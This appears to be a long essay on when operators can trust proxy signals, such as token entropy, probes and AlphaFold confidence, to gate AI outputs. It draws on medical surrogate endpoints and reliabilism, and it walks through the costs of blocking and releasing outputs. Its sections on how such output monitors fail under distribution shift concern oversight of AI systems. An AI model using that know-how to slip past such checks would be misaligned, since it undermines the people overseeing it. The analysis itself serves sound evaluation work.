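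With HIV, treatment that lowered viral load also reduced illness and death. In a 1997 trial by Hammer, Squires and colleagues, 1,156 patients took two older drugs, and half of them also took indinavir, which lowered viral load much further. AIDS or death followed in 6% of the patients on three drugs and 11% of those on two. The link also held in healthier patients. The START trial, which reported in 2015, enrolled 4,685 patients whose immune systems were still healthy, and treated about half of them immediately and the rest later. Serious illness or death occurred in 42 patients in the immediate group and 96 in the delayed group. Regulators now use viral load to approve HIV drugs.

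The drugs stop the virus from copying itself, which both lowers the viral load and prevents the damage. In the slides *Role of Surrogate Outcome Measures in Clinical Trials*, the biostatistician DeMets describes this as the most favourable arrangement for a proxy, in which both the disease and the treatment act on the patient through the thing measured. Viral load doesn't measure a drug's side effects, though, so a new drug still needs separate safety checks.

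Success with one proxy doesn't carry over to related ones. Doctors also track HIV by counting CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, and DeMets lists a case in which treatment raised these counts without any effect on AIDS. Whether a proxy holds can also depend on how someone changes it. Many drugs that lower cholesterol also prevent heart attacks, as the NIH essay notes, but DeMets lists one trial in which lower cholesterol brought no evidence of longer survival.

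### AlphaFold's confidence in protein design

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, gives a confidence score with each prediction. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a correlation of 0.76 between this score and the measured accuracy of predictions for 10,795 protein chains, mostly from natural proteins. Protein designers then used the score on proteins they had invented, which was a considerable distribution shift.

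The confidence of AlphaFold and similar systems in their predictions held up well enough to be useful for selecting proteins designed to attach to a chosen target molecule. In *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning*, Bennett, Coventry and colleagues (2023) found that keeping only the designs for which such a system confidently predicted the intended shape and attachment raised the success rate nearly tenfold. If one design in 1,000 works without the filter, a laboratory that tests 1,000 filtered designs can expect about ten successes instead of one.

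Even so, most designs fail. In *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, Overath, Rygaard and colleagues (2025) collected laboratory results for 3,766 designs, of which 11.6% attached to their targets. AlphaFold's confidence is also a poor guide to how tightly a protein attaches, and it may hardly change when a single mutation ruins the protein. Designers who searched directly for sequences with high confidence often got proteins that didn't work in the laboratory, which is an example of selection pressure.

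These limits do little harm because every design that passes the gate goes to a laboratory, which measures the target itself. A bad design that gets through wastes one experiment, and a decline in the score's usefulness would show up in the next batch of results.

### Sorting the failures by cause

The failures fall into three groups. In some, the population changed, meaning the people, illnesses or images the proxy was applied to. In others, the process that produced the data changed. In CAST, people acted on the proxy. The groups differ in whether a test on existing data could have given a warning.

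| Failure | Main cause | Could existing data have given a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends, 2009 | Population: a new virus, out of season | Hardly, as the data contained no pandemic |
| Image likelihood | Population: a new kind of image | Yes, any simpler set of images |
| Google Flu Trends, 2011–13 | Data collection: probably changes to Google's search engine | Not before launch, but weekly checks would have |
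| Epic sepsis model, version 1 | Data collection: the records included doctors' responses to the illness | Yes, the predictions made before doctors acted |
| X-ray classifier | Data collection: hospital and diagnosis went together in the training data | Yes, X-rays from another hospital |
| Extra heartbeats | People acted on the proxy | No, it took a randomised trial |

A signal can fail for more than one reason. In Indiana, both the patients and the equipment were new to the X-ray classifier. Differences between patient populations also affected the first Epic model, which did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

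Acting on a proxy can also distort the evidence about it. Wong and colleagues point out that an alert from the second Epic model may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and their study used those same orders to decide who had sepsis. Some alerts could therefore have led to the orders that caused them to be counted as correct. Sepsis rates didn't rise after the new model arrived, which suggests the effect was small, but no one could have ruled it out from the AUROC alone.

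CAST shows that a plausible mechanism can still mislead if it explains the wrong step. The mechanism explained why patients with extra heartbeats died more often, but the doctors' decision depended on how the drugs would affect those patients, which the mechanism did not explain.

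## What an explanation adds to a track record

Doctors gave aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone could explain why it worked. Cardiologists had an explanation of why suppressing extra heartbeats should help, but more of the patients they treated this way died. These cases raise the question of why the operators of a gate should want an explanation once their signal has a good track record. Philosophers have debated a general version of this question since the 1970s, and recent experiments on language models provide some evidence.

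### The case for relying on a track record

In 1979 the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed a theory of justified belief called reliabilism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes the argument, which has three steps:

1. Whether a belief is justified depends on how the person came to hold it. Someone who believes a truth out of wishful thinking isn't justified.
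2. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones.
3. Reliability therefore makes the difference. A belief is justified if the process that produced it mostly produces true beliefs.

On this view, the person doesn't need to know why the process works. People could trust their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Goldman left the required success rate vague, well above one half but not necessarily 1. In the opening example, 93.5% of the answers the gate showed to users were right. If that is high enough, a user who believes one of those answers is justified, even if nobody knows why the signal works. According to *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, people in general already think about machine learning this way, though only implicitly.

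Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the idea to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They argue that a doctor is justified in believing an algorithm's result if the algorithm gives trustworthy results most of the time. The evidence for this comes mainly from outside the algorithm. Developers compare its results with known solutions and experimental data, check whether the results depend on arbitrary choices in the model, look at how earlier uses went, and ask experts. These checks go beyond a track record, but none of them requires knowing how the algorithm reaches its results. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the approach to machine learning across the sciences.

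Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations only move the problem of trust from the algorithm to the explanation. Suppose a hospital adds a program that draws a heat map on each skin photograph to show what a cancer classifier responded to. The doctor now has to trust the heat map, and the program that draws it may be as hard to check as the classifier. This is a good objection to explanations that people must take on trust, but some explanations lead to predictions that people can test. If the heat map highlights the ruler beside the mole, the doctor can cover the ruler and see whether the diagnosis changes. Durán and Jongsma later add transparency to their list of reasons for trusting an algorithm and call it necessary, which seems to conflict with their claim that computational reliabilism doesn't require it.

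The best-known practical argument for relying on unexplained signals comes from medicine. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) reconstructs it from a 2019 article by the philosopher Alex John London. Doctors know that many drugs are associated with patients getting better, but have no theory or known mechanism to explain why. They can still use these drugs responsibly because trials measure what the drugs do. Machine-learning systems also lack a theory and a known mechanism, so careful testing should be able to make up for those gaps too.

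London's examples include lithium, which doctors have used to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. He also gives examples of theories that did harm, where trials were a better guide. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing as much breast tissue as possible would stop cancer from returning, but trials showed this was false. Researchers expected high doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but in one trial people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A had more cancer and more deaths than the control group.

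London concludes that insisting on simple models even when they are less accurate is a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer a system they can interpret to a more accurate one they can't. That preference could mean the less accurate system does more good. Suppose doctors are right 80% of the time on their own. If 40% of them follow a system that is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy rises by 4 percentage points. If 90% of them follow a system that is right 85% of the time, it rises by 4.5. This argument applies less to an automatic gate, which withholds answers whether or not anyone finds it convincing.

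### The clairvoyant who never checked

In 1980 the philosopher Laurence BonJour challenged reliabilism with an imaginary man named Norman. Norman has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence that such powers exist or that he has one. One day his power leads him to believe that the President is in New York City. A reliable process produced this belief, so it is justified according to reliabilism. But Norman has no reason to hold it, and BonJour thinks it clearly isn't justified, which would mean that reliability isn't enough for justification.

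Goldman later answered that people judge beliefs using mental lists of processes they approve or disapprove of, and that clairvoyance resembles things on the disapproved list. He can therefore explain why Norman's belief seems unjustified without conceding that it is. Another philosopher, Jack Lyons, concedes that reliability isn't enough. He argues that for a belief that doesn't rest on inference to be justified, it must also come from a system that developed through learning and innate constraints, as eyesight did. Norman's power doesn't seem to have developed that way. Neither reply helps much with a newly invented signal, which is on nobody's list and has no such history.

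The most important detail for a gate is that Norman has never checked his power. Suppose he writes down 200 beliefs about where the President is, compares them with the newspapers and finds that all 200 are right. He still doesn't know how his power works, but he now has good reason to trust it. Operators with 1,000 marked answers are in a similar position. BonJour's case therefore counts against using an untested signal that happens to be reliable, but it doesn't show that operators need an explanation as well as a track record.

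Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, raise a more practical form of BonJour's worry. People who act on a system's results can't see whether it is reliable, so they need reasons they can state and defend. Most users will have to get those reasons from people who certify the system. Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability depends on the user. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a beginner may take this as certain, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. Similarly, a doctor who thinks every answer that passes a gate is verified will form more false beliefs than one who knows 6.5% of those answers are wrong.

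A justified belief also doesn't settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma give the example of an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics immediately, while another waits for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both can cite the same reliable prediction.

### Causes and mechanisms

In 2007, the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally requires evidence both that the supposed cause makes a difference to the effect and that a mechanism connects them (the Russo-Williamson thesis). A correlation alone may come from chance or from an unmeasured third factor, and most such accidental correlations have no plausible mechanism behind them. Finding a mechanism isn't enough on its own either, because other mechanisms in the body may cancel its effect.

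Supporters of evidence-based medicine usually give mechanisms less weight. A well-run randomised trial assigns the drug by chance, so unmeasured factors are unlikely to explain a large difference between the groups. A defender of the thesis can accept this and add that a good result is evidence that some mechanism exists, even if nobody knows what it is. Aspirin then meets the requirement, but so does any drug that does well in a good trial, and the thesis no longer requires what most people would call an explanation.

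It is also unclear how far the thesis applies to gates, because a gate doesn't need its signal to cause anything. Sailors can stay in harbour when the barometer falls without believing that barometers cause storms. But holding the needle up won't stop a storm, so anyone who tries to improve the target by changing the signal needs the signal to cause the target.

Knowing what a barometer responds to is useful even to someone who only wants a forecast. Suppose a sailor with twenty years of harbour records carries the barometer up a hill. Near sea level, air pressure falls by about 12 hectopascals per 100 metres of height, so a 200-metre climb lowers the reading by about 24 hectopascals, enough to suggest a storm. The harbour records don't show this effect, but anyone who knows that the barometer measures the weight of the air above it can predict the false alarm, estimate the drop and correct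 for it.

### What a track record leaves out

The hill illustrates a general argument against relying on a track record alone. Operators can use statistics to extend a measured error rate to more cases drawn in the same way. To extend it to a different kind of case, they must assume that whatever produces the correlation is also present in the new cases, and they can't tell from the track record what that is.

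Philosophers call a version of this difficulty the generality problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists among the three most discussed objections to reliabilism. Every answer belongs to many groups at once, such as answers by this model, answers about medicine and answers about medicine in Spanish, and the signal may work well in one group and badly in another. Token entropy did so in Althoubi's comparison, even within a single model, so it had no single level of reliability.

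London replies that developers should test a system on more varied data, look for the conditions in which its accuracy drops, and restrict it to the uses they have tested. Ratti and Zuchowski compare this to drug development, in which trials establish the dose, type of patient and timing for which a drug works, and the limits beyond which it doesn't. Developers of machine-learning systems could document similar limits, including the users, equipment and input data for which a system is reliable. A new hospital could then compare its own conditions with the documented ones.

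This is good practice, but developers can't test everything. Just 20 yes-or-no differences between new cases and old ones, such as a different language or the presence of a table, make more than a million combinations. To choose sensibly which to test, developers need some idea of what the signal responds to. Ratti and Zuchowski give the example of a system that recognises COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, these symptoms may become less typical. Developers can anticipate this problem only if they know that the system uses the symptoms, or can connect what it learned to what they know about the disease. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, likewise argues that an account of a system's reliability must include its internal features.

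The same disagreement arises over a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low risk because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Using the score to decide who could go home would have been dangerous. London answers that the score accurately measured the risk of death under normal care, and that nobody had tested it for deciding who needs care. That is true, but knowing how asthma patients were treated made the danger obvious before anyone was sent home.

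The comparison with medicine is also imperfect, because an AI model can change overnight. In Althoubi's study, just switching on Qwen3-8B's reasoning mode made high confidence a sign that an answer was wrong instead of right. People can expect aspirin to work next year without knowing how it works, because the molecule stays the same and human bodies change slowly. Operators who rely on an unknown mechanism need some reason to think that it is stable, and there is usually a much better reason for drugs than for AI models.

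### Two probes with the same track record

If explanations help when conditions change, a signal based on some knowledge of how a model works should be more reliable after such a change than one that merely fits past data. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* on five tasks, mostly using Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

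For each task, the researchers first set out the steps that lead to a right answer. One task, PriceTag, asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. This requires comparing the price with each limit and combining the results. Using interventions of the kind described in the next subsection, the researchers looked for the places in the model's activations that hold such intermediate results and affect its answer. They then tried to predict whether the model's answers were correct, first on ordinary prompts and then on altered ones, such as prompts with a lira sign instead of a dollar sign. Each of the five tasks had two such alterations.

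The best method, *counterfactual simulation*, copies the relevant part of the activations from a new prompt into prompts the model is known to answer correctly, and checks whether the answers change in the way the account of the task implies. It beat the other methods on eight of the ten alterations and improved average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods.

A simpler comparison in the same study is more informative about track records. The researchers trained one ordinary probe on activations at the last prompt token, a common choice, and another on activations at the place they had identified as affecting the answer. The table gives both probes' AUROC on PriceTag and on RAVEL, a set of factual questions.

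| Task and prompts | Probe at the last token | Probe at the causal location |
|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, original | 0.955 | 0.955 |
| PriceTag, different currency sign | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| PriceTag, typing errors | 0.840 | 0.862 |
| RAVEL, original | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| RAVEL, different language | 0.808 | 0.910 |
| RAVEL, different examples in the prompt | 0.858 | 0.917 |

On the original prompts the two probes were equally good, so their track records gave no reason to prefer either. Over the four altered sets, the probe at the causal location averaged 0.85 and the other averaged 0.78. An operator who knew which activations affected the answer would have chosen the better probe before seeing any altered prompts. That knowledge would not have kept the probe's score from falling to 0.693 when the currency sign changed.

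The setting was favourable to this kind of knowledge. The researchers chose alterations that leave the logic of the task unchanged, and for PriceTag they knew that logic completely. For MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering subjects from abstract algebra to international law, they knew little more than that the model has to pick an option, and the causal methods did no better than plain confidence on the original questions. A gate for free-text medical answers would be closer to MMLU than to PriceTag, or harder still.

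### The same idea applied to code

*Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) applies the test to programming. Two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, wrote programs and then judged with a single "Yes" or "No" whether each program was correct. The models were mediocre judges, with balanced accuracies between 57% and 74%, where guessing gives 50%. The signal has to predict whether the verdict is right, so rejecting a faulty program counts as a success. A signal that does this could be used to decide which verdicts to accept and which programs to test properly.

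To find the part of the activations that controls the verdict, Campos and colleagues used a method that resembles debugging. A programmer who wants to know which variable determines a program's output can pause two runs at the same point, copy one variable from the first run into the second, and let the second continue. If the second run now produces the first run's output, that variable controls it. For a language model, the steps are:

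1. Run the model on program A, which it correctly accepts, and record the activations $h_A$ at one layer, at the last token of the prompt.
2. Run it on program B, which it correctly rejects, and pause at the same point, where the activations are $h_B$.
3. Replace part of $h_B$ with the corresponding part of $h_A$ and let the model finish.
4. If it now accepts program B, the replaced part controls the verdict.

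A model has no labelled variables, so the method has to learn which part to replace. It looks for a few directions in the space of activations, six in this study, which together form the *causal subspace*. If the columns of a matrix $R$ are these directions, the altered activations are

$$h' = h_B + RR^\top(h_A - h_B).$$

For example, suppose that activations have only two numbers, with $h_A = (7, 1)$ and $h_B = (2, 1)$, and that there is a single direction, $(0.6, 0.8)$. Along this direction, A has the value 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5 and B has the value 2. The formula gives $h' = (3.8, 3.4)$, which matches A along the direction and B at right angles to it. Training adjusts $R$ over up to 20,480 pairs of programs until the swap reverses the verdict when A and B have different verdicts and leaves it unchanged when they have the same one.

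Campos and colleagues then trained a small probe, the *value probe*, to read "Yes" or "No" from the six values alone. Its score is how far its reading is from 50%, so a 95% reading of "Yes" scores 0.45 and a 55% reading scores 0.05. The idea is that a clear internal verdict is more likely to be right than a vague one.

They tested the signals on a different programming language, using the same problems in Python, C++ and Java, and on a different benchmark. LiveCodeBench consists of contest puzzles, while BigCodeBench has practical tasks that use software libraries. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the verdict is right.

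| Model and signal | Same language | New language | LiveCodeBench to BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench to LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Qwen3-Coder, ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Qwen3-Coder, counterfactual simulation | 0.759 | 0.728 | 0.453 | 0.680 |
| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.542 | 0.536 | 0.598 | 0.544 |
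| gpt-oss, ordinary probe | 0.774 | 0.668 | 0.478 | 0.476 |
| gpt-oss, counterfactual simulation | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.572 | 0.556 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.713 | 0.646 | 0.599 | 0.605 |

For Qwen3-Coder, the three trained signals again had almost identical track records in the original language, scoring between 0.758 and 0.761. In a new language, the ordinary probe's score fell by 0.093 and the two causal methods' scores fell by 0.031 each. There, out of 100 random pairs of a right and a wrong verdict, the value probe would rank about 73 correctly, the ordinary probe 67 and plain confidence 64. Averaged over the six changes of language, the value probe beat the best non-causal signal for each change by 0.042 (95% interval ±0.021). Probes on six random directions scored only 0.48 to 0.61, so the gain didn't come simply from using fewer numbers.

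The advantage did not hold in other settings. With gpt-oss, every trained signal lost between 0.07 and 0.12 in a new language, and neither causal method was significantly ahead. When Campos and colleagues trained the signals on LiveCodeBench and used them on BigCodeBench, all three trained signals for Qwen3-Coder fell below 0.5, worse than guessing, while confidence stayed at 0.552. In the other direction, the value probe reached 0.695, close to confidence at 0.669.

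The results also depended on what was being predicted. The causal methods were no better than the best other signals at predicting whether the program itself was correct, even for Qwen3-Coder in a new language, where the value probe scored 0.810, an ordinary probe 0.790 and confidence 0.755. Much of the information in these signals reflected how hard the problem was, which is little help in choosing between two solutions to the same problem.

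Judging by the two studies, knowing which activations affect an answer can help in choosing a signal that will keep working when conditions change, but it doesn't guarantee success. Earlier findings reviewed by Campos and colleagues were also mixed on whether directions with a causal role generalise better.

### Why controlling a verdict does not make it right

The gpt-oss results show why there is no such guarantee. At layers 17 to 21, swapping the causal subspace produced the intended verdict in 91% to 95% of cases, so the subspace controlled the verdict almost completely. But in a new language, the value probe at those layers scored 0.52 to 0.58, no better than random directions. At layers 11 and 13, the swaps worked 54% to 64% of the time, while the probe scored 0.56 to 0.68.

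A swap tests whether some part of the activations determines what the model answers. Whether the answer is correct also depends on the program. Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the activations at some layer encode "Yes" or "No" equally clearly in every case. Copying those activations into another run would reliably change the verdict. But a score based on their clarity would have an AUROC of about 0.5, because it would be the same for right and wrong verdicts. Something like this may have happened at the later layers of gpt-oss, though the experiments don't establish it.

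Huang and colleagues similarly found that, in their tasks, activations with more control over the answer were generally better at predicting whether it was right, but that some early layers had strong control and little predictive value. They suggest that the model computes the results in these layers easily, whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

A successful swap shows that this part of the activations can change the model's verdict, but not that the model normally computes its verdict there. Campos and colleagues point out that a swap can work through pathways the model doesn't normally use, and that different subspaces can produce the same effect.

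### Predicting where a signal will fail

The causal subspace is only a partial explanation, because it locates something that affects the verdict but doesn't explain when a clear verdict will be correct. An operator couldn't have used it to predict that the signals would keep working after a change from Python to Java but fail on BigCodeBench. The explanation of semantic entropy does better, because it implies that the signal will miss errors the model repeats every time. The explanation of image likelihood implies that simple images will score as familiar even when they aren't. An engineer could predict both of these failures before running a test.

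A plausible reason for a signal to work is not yet an explanation of this kind. Campos and colleagues also tested EigenScore, which measures how much a model's internal states vary across several attempts at the same problem. Like semantic entropy, it relies on the idea that a model that knows how to solve a problem should produce similar solutions. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, EigenScore predicted which problems the model would mostly solve with an AUROC of 0.504, while confidence reached 0.877. One possible reason is that correct programs can differ greatly, but the study didn't test this.

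An explanation that predicts failures also makes testing more efficient. Suppose operators can mark 500 answers and are worried about ten possible changes in conditions. If they divide the marking evenly, they get 50 answers per change, and an error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If an explanation predicts failures under two of the ten changes, they can mark 200 answers for each, which halves the margin to 5.5 points, and use the last 100 on a random sample from the other eight to check the explanation. If the signal fails there as well, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, and the operators should trust the signal only in conditions where they have measured it.

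## Deciding what the signal may do and how much evidence that needs

A company that uses a signal to decide which customer complaints to read first can need much less evidence than one that uses the same signal, with the same error rates, to approve payments. An error in sorting complaints makes someone wait longer, while an error in approving payments can send money to a thief. Operators should therefore decide what the signal may do before they decide whether it is good enough. For each possible use, they need to know how much harm an error would do, whether anyone could undo it and whether anyone would notice.

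### Five uses, in order of rising stakes

The least risky use of the signal is *ordering a review queue*. If 600 reports are waiting and reviewers read 200 a day, a bad report with a good score might wait until the third day instead of the first. The reviewers still find it, and the operators can see how long it waited. But this is true only if reviewers get to the end of the queue. If 600 new reports arrive every day, nobody reads the lowest-ranked 400, and they are in effect released without a check because of their scores.

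A signal can also *choose among candidates*, as DeepConf does when it discards low-confidence reasoning traces before a vote. The user gets an answer either way, so the harm from an error is how much worse that answer is than the one a simpler method, such as a plain vote, would have given. Users can't notice the error because they never see the other candidates, but operators can detect it by running the simpler method on a sample of questions and comparing the results. Operators should also check that the signal can rank answers to the same question and doesn't mainly reflect how hard each question is.

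*Sending cases to a stronger check* means passing flagged outputs to a human reviewer, a larger model or a set of tests. A false flag causes one unnecessary check and some delay, while a missed bad output is released. Misses matter more if reviewers used to read everything, because they no longer check outputs with good scores. If nobody checked outputs before, the signal can only add protection, unless people become less careful because they trust it.

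*Blocking* a good output may annoy the user for a moment, or it may do serious harm, for example when a doctor needs to know a dose immediately. The user usually notices the block and can sometimes get it reversed, if the operators provide a way to appeal. The operators may not notice the mistake, because an output that was never sent has no result to compare with the prediction. If a gate blocked every question in Spanish, its log would list many bad outputs caught, and the mistake would stay hidden until someone read a sample of them.

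The riskiest use is *releasing with no other check*, in which a good score replaces a person or a test that would otherwise examine the output. An error can then do as much harm as the output allows, such as giving a patient the wrong dose or deleting a database. Often nobody can undo the harm, and nobody is looking for it. A gate can also end up being used this way without anyone deciding that it should. The hospital's gate in the opening example withholds doubtful answers, but if the doctors stop checking the answers it shows, a low entropy score becomes the only check.

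### How often a flag is right

Whether a gate is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of error happens as well as how much harm it does, because one kind may be far more common than the other. Suppose a chat service produces a million outputs a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its gate catches 90% of the harmful outputs and flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones. That makes 900 correct flags and 9,990 false ones, so only about 8% of flags are correct, and 100 harmful outputs still get through.

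If the service blocks everything flagged, it stops 900 harmful outputs at the price of 9,990 false blocks. Blocking pays only if a miss costs more than 9,990/900, or about 11 times as much as a false block. In general, if $b$ is the share of outputs that are bad, $c$ the share of bad outputs caught and $f$ the false positive rate, the break-even ratio is

$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a false block}} = \frac{(1-b)\,f}{b\,c}.$$

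The ratio depends heavily on $b$, which is often the quantity operators know least about. In the table, the gate stays the same and only the number of bad outputs changes.

| Bad outputs per million | Flags | Share of flags that are right | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,089 | 0.9% | 111 |
| 1,000 | 10,890 | 8.3% | 11 |
| 10,000 | 18,900 | 48% | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 91% | 0.1 |

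A company that tests a gate on requests that are half harmful and half harmless will therefore see nearly every flag confirmed, and may be surprised by the complaints from real users. The false positive rate matters just as much. If it is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio for 1,000 bad outputs doubles to 22. A test on a few hundred harmless outputs could easily miss that difference.

The same gate can be worth its cost in one use but not in another. Suppose a human check costs $2 and reviewers recognise 95% of the harmful outputs they read. Checking the 10,890 flagged outputs costs $21,780 and stops 855 harmful ones, or about $25 for each one stopped. If the service previously released every output unread, adding this check is worth the money if a harmful output causes more than about $25 of damage.

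Now suppose that reviewers used to read all million outputs, and the service wants them to read only the flagged ones. Before the change, the reviewers missed 50 harmful outputs each month. Afterwards 145 get through, because the gate misses 100 and the reviewers miss 45. The service saves almost $2 million on checks and releases 95 more harmful outputs, a saving of about $20,800 for each one. So the change pays only if a harmful output does *less* than $20,800 of damage. That is surely true of spam, but it may well not be true of medical advice or of commands that an agent runs on a bank's computers.

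These sums put both kinds of error on one scale, which is difficult. A false block affects the user, while a miss may injure someone who has never used the service. The company choosing the ratio may bear little of either harm. An average also hides rare disasters. If one miss in 10,000 costs $500 million, the average miss costs at least $50,000, even though almost every observed miss cost little.

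### What medicine asks of a proxy

Operators can estimate these costs and still not know whether the signal's error rates will hold up when people rely on it. Medicine has worked on a similar problem for decades, because a trial that waits for patients to die or recover is slow and expensive. In *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard. A proxy may stand in for the target only if a test for a treatment's effect on the proxy is also a valid test for its effect on the target. For this to work, the proxy has to "capture" any relationship between the treatment and the target. With $Z$ for the treatment, $S$ for the proxy and $T$ for the target, the central condition is

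$$P(T \mid S, Z) = P(T \mid S).$$

Once a doctor knows a patient's value on the proxy, knowing which treatment the patient received does not help the doctor predict the target any better.

Suppose that 5% of patients with a low blood reading die, compared with 20% of patients with a high one, and that a drug raises the share of patients with low readings from 30% to 80%. If Prentice's condition holds, deaths fall from 15.5% to 8%. But if the drug also damages the heart and adds 10 percentage points to every treated patient's risk, deaths rise to 18%. In that case, 15% of treated patients with low readings die and 30% of those with high readings, which is the same 15-point gap as without the drug. The correlation across patients doesn't reveal the harm because the drug raises every treated patient's risk by the same amount.

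Fluoride treatment for brittle bones failed in this way. DeMets's *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes* describes a trial in 202 postmenopausal women, in which sodium fluoride increased bone density in the spine by 35%. Denser bones normally break less, yet the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 among those on placebo. A proxy can also make a good treatment look harmful. In a trial of strict blood-sugar control with 1,441 diabetic patients, small deformities in the blood vessels of the eye tended to get worse at first, but with longer follow-up the treatment clearly reduced visual impairment.

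Prentice's condition is hard to verify. Researchers can check whether the treatment still predicts the target after they account for the proxy, but failing to find a remaining effect doesn't prove that there is none. The full set of conditions also requires a demonstrated effect on the target, which would make the proxy unnecessary. An attempt to calculate the proportion of a treatment's effect that the proxy explains gave 134% for one pair of cancer trials. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for researchers planning trials, treats the conditions as important in concept but of limited practical use. According to *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process*, meeting them doesn't establish causation either, because an unmeasured factor may influence both the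 proxy and the target.

### Comparing effects across trials

The 134% comes from Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, who proposed a more practical standard. They measure two correlations. At the level of individual patients, they ask whether those with better values on the proxy also do better on the target, after removing differences between trials and treatments. At the level of trials, they ask whether treatments that improve the proxy more also improve the target more. If $\alpha_i$ is the treatment's effect on the proxy in trial $i$ and $\beta_i$ its effect on the target, the simplest version of the second measure is

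$$R^2_{\text{trial}} = \mathrm{corr}(\alpha_i, \beta_i)^2.$$

A value of 1 would mean that the effect on the proxy predicts the effect on the target exactly.

One of their examples uses four trials of chemotherapy for advanced ovarian cancer, with 1,194 patients. The proxy was the time until the disease progressed, and the target was survival. Four trials are too few to give a useful correlation, so the researchers treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate small trial, which gave 50 units in all. $R^2$ was 0.89 across patients and 0.94 across units, and they accepted the proxy. Using data from the hospitals alone, they also predicted the treatment's effect on survival in one of the smaller trials from its effect on the proxy. They predicted that the treatment would lengthen survival by about 19%, and the observed figure was about 15%, but both estimates were too uncertain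 to rule out no effect.

The other example was a trial of interferon for an eye disease called macular degeneration. The proxy was the change in a patient's vision after six months, and the target was the change after a year. $R^2$ was only 0.48 across patients and 0.69 across the 36 hospitals, and the researchers rejected the proxy, even though it looked clearly valid because it was the same measurement taken earlier.

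The required correlation is partly a matter of convention. *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia* uses limits from IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments. Under these limits, a correlation between treatment effects is strong support for a proxy at 0.85 or more and weak support at 0.7 or less. The eye trial's 0.69 is a squared correlation, so the figure to compare with these limits is 0.83, just short of strong. *Radiographic progression-free survival as a surrogate endpoint for overall survival*, a study of prostate cancer, applies the upper limit more strictly by requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to reach 0.85. For the eye trial, the lower end is roughly 0.72.

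The data should come from randomised trials. *Survival and Surrogate Biomarkers in Interventional Oncology Trials* explains that patients who start out healthier may, for that reason, receive different treatments, have better values on the proxy and live longer. Assigning treatments at random removes that difference in initial health between the treatment groups.

For AI systems, the closest thing to a treatment is a change to the system, such as a new model version or a new prompt. Suppose four updates change a model's average entropy by −0.3, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, and its error rate by +2, −3, 0 and +1 percentage points. The correlation between the changes in entropy and error rate is only 0.09. Within each version, high-entropy answers may still be wrong far more often than low-entropy ones. Entropy would then help in choosing which of a version's answers to check, but would be little help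 in judging whether the next version is better.

So the medical standard doesn't apply equally to every gate. A gate that sorts the outputs of one unchanging model resembles a diagnostic test, and correlation across cases is close to all the evidence its operators need. They also need evidence about changes if they use the signal to compare versions, select outputs with high scores, or train a model to produce them. This evidence is easier to get than in medicine. A company can switch the gate on for a random half of its traffic, have people grade a sample from each half, and see within days whether the gate reduces errors.

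### Approving first and confirming later

Medicine also has a procedure for promising proxies that haven't met the full standard. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts "validated" proxies for ordinary approval and "reasonably likely" ones for accelerated approval, which requires the manufacturer to confirm the benefit afterwards. Patients with few other options can get a drug years earlier this way.

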